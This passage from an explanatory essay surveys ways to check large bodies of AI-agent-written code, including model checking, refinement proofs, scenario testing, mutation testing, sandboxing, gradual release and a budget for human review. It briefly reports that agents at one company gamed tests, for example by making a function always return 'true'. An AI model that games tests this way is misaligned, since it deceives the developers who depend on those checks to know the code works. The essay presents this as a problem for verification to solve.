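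For that, Brooker uses *model checking*. The model is a simplified formal description of the protocol, and each of its states records the time, who owns the lock and what information each computer has. A tool called Veil starts from the initial state and works out every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, checking each one against rules such as "at most one client holds a lease that it judges valid". If some order of delays and crashes leads to two holders, Veil will find it, even if no tester would have thought of it.

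The number of states grows so fast that Brooker had to limit the model to two clients, three steps and three writes. Veil still explored 10,198,126 different states. This search would miss a fault that needs three clients, so the client also comes with a proof by induction that covers any number of clients. The proof shows that the rule holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

The code could be wrong even if the model is right. A *refinement proof* shows that every step the core can take corresponds to something the model allows, so properties proved about the model also hold for the core. Brooker uses this to prove that each new holder gets a higher fence number than the last, and that a fenced write succeeds only if the writer owned the lock at that moment.

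The outer part and its interaction with the core still need checking. *Deterministic simulation* runs the client against imitation databases while injecting failures and unusual delays. The simulator controls all timing and randomness, so a developer can replay a failing run exactly. The simulations also force 15 rare events that random runs might never reach. At every step, the simulation uses the same Lean code as Veil to check whether the client is in a state that the model allows.

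Brooker also tests the checks themselves, by making deliberate changes that the proofs, the model checker and the simulations should detect. One change adds a false claim that no second client ever acquires the lock, and Veil has to find a run that disproves it. If Veil couldn't, the lock would never pass from one client to another in the model, and the rule against two holders would hold trivially. Ordinary unit tests are the last layer. They prove much less, but they run quickly enough to catch simple mistakes after each change.

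### What could still be wrong with the lock client

The imitation databases behave as the specification assumes. If the real DynamoDB handles some failed write differently, the proofs, the model and the simulations all share the mistake, and only a run against the real database could expose it. In notes on a talk by Ion Stoica, Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) calls this the model gap, meaning that the real world is always broader than any model of it.

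Brooker acknowledges several other dependencies. The proofs about the code depend on Aeneas translating it correctly, and the proof for any number of clients relies on cvc5, a separate automatic prover. The specification also has to match what programmers expect of a lock. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) points out that a program a model derives from a wrong specification will be wrong in the same way.

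None of the properties above concerns speed or cost. Brooker made a broader version of this point in an earlier essay, *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (2022), where he said that formal methods solve at most half of his problems.

Brooker's estimate of the bug density is a forecast based on how he built the client, not on a count of bugs that users found. His experience makes him well placed to estimate it, but probably also helps explain why three hours were enough. The lock client also does only one job, is presumably far smaller than 100,000 lines, and already existed in an older Java version. Brooker wouldn't set the same standard for most business logic, which makes up much of an invoicing system.

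### Scenarios in place of proofs

StrongDM, a company that builds security software, uses less formal checks. In July 2025 it formed a three-person AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents made little progress until the team added tests, and that the agents then took shortcuts, such as making a function always return "true".

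The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base, like held-out tests. A model can judge the results. The team then estimates "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

A high satisfaction score can hide a serious fault. If one scenario in 100 covers an oversized discount and the program always gets it wrong, satisfaction could still be 99 percent. McCarthy also writes that the scenarios "drive" the agents. If the agents choose their next changes based on the results, the scenarios gradually stop being held-out tests, even if the agents never see them.

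The team built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. It can also use the copies to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. But if the copy of Okta accepts an expired login that the real one refuses, a program can pass every scenario and still fail in use.

StrongDM has released two of the resulting programs. Crosley's line counts in *The Dark Factory Verification Layer* add up to about 32,000. McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores and no count of faults that reached users, so it is hard to tell how well the method works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does and that regulators aren't prepared for it.

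### Checks against the outside world

Roy's Kitchen Loop relies more on effects that the program's author can't fake. An agent uses the product as a customer would, reports what breaks, fixes it, and checks that everything else still works. One of the two products is a cryptocurrency trading toolkit. To test it, the system makes a trade on a copy of the blockchain and checks whether the account balances changed as they should. If a faulty program reported a successful trade that never happened, the balances would not have changed. Roy mentions a feature that failed completely although all 38 of its unit tests passed.

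A fresh agent that knows nothing about the code also runs sealed acceptance tests, models from other companies review each change, and the loop pauses if its quality measures get worse. In seven weeks the system merged 1,094 pull requests at about 38 cents each, and its regression checks found no regressions. Roy is reporting on his own system, though, and the checks could have missed some. In Bun's case, people found 19 regressions after the whole test suite had passed.

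Peter Lavigne's proposal is more modest. He concludes that he must always verify AI-generated code but need not always read it, as quoted in Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026). His experiment combined property-based tests with mutation testing on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of three and five with words.

The combination can help find code that does something nobody asked for, which ordinary tests miss. In an example from a summary of Lavigne's article, a function doubles a number and also prints a message. Changing the message makes no test fail, so the surviving mutant points to the extra line. A line in the invoice function that copies the customer's address into a public log would show up in the same way. Someone then has to look at each surviving mutant, and a 100,000-line program could have thousands.

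FizzBuzz is a very easy case. In a reader discussion of the article, one commenter objected that it has practically no complexity, whereas real projects involve harder questions about performance and future changes. *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) quotes Lavigne as saying that, for now, setting up the constraints takes more work than reading the code.

### Results from larger programs

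AWS Emulator, which Amazon released in November 2026, imitates more than 200 of the company's online services so that developers can test programs on their own computers. Thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). Agents also did the testing, according to *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (Sivasubramanian, 2026). Willison (2026) counts 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in the first three weeks, or about 1,400 a day, so people can hardly have read more than a small part of the code.

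Outsiders can still test the emulator by comparing its behaviour with that of the real AWS services. *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (patricet, 2026) reports that it passed 66 of 72 checks but had problems with Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud services. Amazon publishes scores for how faithfully the emulator imitates each service, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) lists documented limits concerning access permissions, regions and data held only in memory. These shortcomings matter because other agents will use the emulator to decide whether their own programs work.

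Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used stricter checks on an even larger body of agent-written code. Their agents translated functions from CPython, the standard version of Python, into Lean. The agents had to test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. An agent that hadn't written the translation then had to approve the result. The project has accepted 4,071 functions this way and now has 613,318 lines. It has also produced 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

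The failures that developers describe in public mostly fall short of total collapse. In *Using AI to review AI-Generated code*, Locke (2026) describes having OpenAI's Astra build an add-on for displaying comments on websites. It worked, but was practically unusable on a page with more than 200 comments. A DeepSeek model then found several of the performance problems for 22 cents, while Claude Opus cost much more and found mostly different faults. The closest case to a large failure may be the company that adopted about 241,000 lines of agent-built code in one step and discovered many of the defects only under real load. Companies have little reason to publicise worse cases, so we can't infer much from how few are reported.

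### Limiting the harm

Some faults will get past any affordable set of checks, so it also matters how much damage they can do.

A memory-safe language is one of the easiest protections to apply because the compiler applies it to all 100,000 lines. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as not corrupting memory, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Memory-safe languages enforce some rules of the first kind. The order in which to apply discount and tax is set by a rule of the second kind, and the compiler accepts either order.

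Narrow permissions limit what a program can access. The invoice function takes an order and returns a total. If it can't open files or use the network, it can't copy the customer's address into a public log. It can still return €14.80 instead of €14.40, or charge one favoured customer nothing, because it has permission to return a total. A daily limit on the code that issues refunds would at least cap the loss.

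Isolation keeps a crash or a break-in within one part of a system, for example by running that part in its own virtual machine. It must also protect secrets. If an unread component has access to the key for approving software updates, an attacker who takes over that component can use the key to replace the trusted ones. Appel points out that anyone who relies on isolation must then verify the mechanism that provides it. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Amazon's proofs about key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine. Such proofs can be worth the effort because the same mechanism can contain many different unread programs.

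With a gradual release, only a few customers get the new program at first. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 orders a day and the program gets one order in 1,000 wrong. Releasing it to everyone would produce about ten wrong invoices a day, while sending only 1 percent of orders through it would produce about one every ten days. But by the rule of three, it would take 3,000 orders, or 30 days at 100 orders a day, to have a 95 percent chance of producing even one wrong invoice. Gradual release works well for frequent, obvious faults. For rare ones, it reduces the harm per day but also delays their discovery, and a saboteur could write code that does no harm until everyone has the program.

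Monitoring detects crashes, error messages and slow responses, but it misses wrong totals because they look like any others. To catch them, the shop could run the new program alongside the old one for a month, send only the old program's invoices and investigate every difference. If it has no old program, an accountant could recalculate a few randomly chosen invoices each week.

If something goes wrong, the shop can go back to the previous version, provided that version can still read the data the new one has written. Reverting restores the program but doesn't undo what the new version did. The shop can correct a wrong invoice if it kept the original order, and restore deleted records if it has a backup, but it can't take back a leaked address.

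### How to spend 40 hours on 100,000 lines

Suppose an agent submits a 100,000-line invoicing system and the shop has 40 hours of expert time to decide whether to use it. At 400 lines an hour, reading just 16 percent of the code would take all 40 hours. Bejar (2026), in *We Have a Code Review Problem*, argues for deliberately choosing where to focus review effort instead of spreading it evenly. Here is one possible division, with illustrative hours. Nobody has tested whether this split works better than another.

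| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| First look, and deciding whether to continue | 2 |
| Specification | 10 |
| Interfaces and permissions | 5 |
| Security-critical core | 10 |
| Independent tests | 10 |
| Random sample of the rest | 3 |

Compilers, fuzzers and automated reviewers can run on the whole program in the meantime, and that time doesn't count towards the 40 hours. A University of Cambridge lecture says code review is cheap but varies in reliability, and recommends relying more on type systems and proofs as the tools that write the code become less reliable.

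The specification gets ten hours because every other check depends on it. The accountant can help check it without reading a formal document. A tool called PICK, which Metadata describes, compares several possible specifications, finds concrete cases on which they differ and asks a person to classify them. For the invoice function, the accountant would see the notebooks and the pen with two possible totals, €14.40 and €14.80, and choose one. She would also have to decide what happens when the discount is larger than the order. *PDD Kit*, a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), is similarly designed to turn people's answers into a specification, which two reviewers must approve before agents prove or test the code against it.

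Five hours on interfaces should be enough to list the files, databases and outside services that each part uses, and to remove any access it doesn't need. The reviewer can also check the data that parts pass to one another, such as whether an amount is in euros or cents and whether it already includes the discount.

She uses the ten hours for the core to read the code that handles payments, passwords and permissions, where one mistake can do the most damage. At 200 lines an hour, half the usual maximum, she can read 2,000 lines. If the agent has scattered this code across the program, she should ask it to gather the code in one place, much as Brooker separated his core from the rest.

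The accountant gets five hours, half of the testing time. At two minutes per order, she can work out 150 totals without seeing the program's answers. If 100 of these are random orders and all of them pass, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 3 percent, which is a weak result for an invoicing system. The other 50 orders can be awkward cases. A different model can write a second invoice calculator from the approved specification and run both programs on 100,000 past orders. The reviewer then spends the remaining five hours investigating orders where the two programs disagree.

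In three hours she can read 12 random files of 100 lines each. If 50 of 1,000 files contain the same bad pattern, she has a 46 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Because that chance is modest, the plan allots little time to the sample, but this is the only part of the plan in which a person reads code that nobody had a reason to suspect.

The core and the sample come to 13 hours of close reading. At two good one-hour sessions a day, that alone takes seven working days, so the 40 hours won't fit into a week.

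The division of effort would be different for other software. A photo editor that can't use the network needs less time on security and more on trying it out. For a lock client, most of the effort might go to proofs.

The reviewer can also refuse the submission. Bejar describes a developer under pressure to review a pull request of more than 40,000 lines, which would take over 100 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The first two hours of the 40-hour plan are for checking whether a submission is worth the other 38. Good reasons to stop include tests that check nothing, payment code that the agent can't separate from the rest, and a program that needs unrestricted access to customers' data. Refusing delays a project less than it did when people wrote the code, since an agent can often produce another version within days.

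Asking for the same program in smaller pieces lets the reviewer reject a bad design after the first few, and each piece can have its own specification and tests. It doesn't reduce the reading, because 250 pieces of 400 lines still take 250 hours to read. Asking for less code is better still. If the shop only needs new discount rules, the agent can change those and leave the existing payment system alone.
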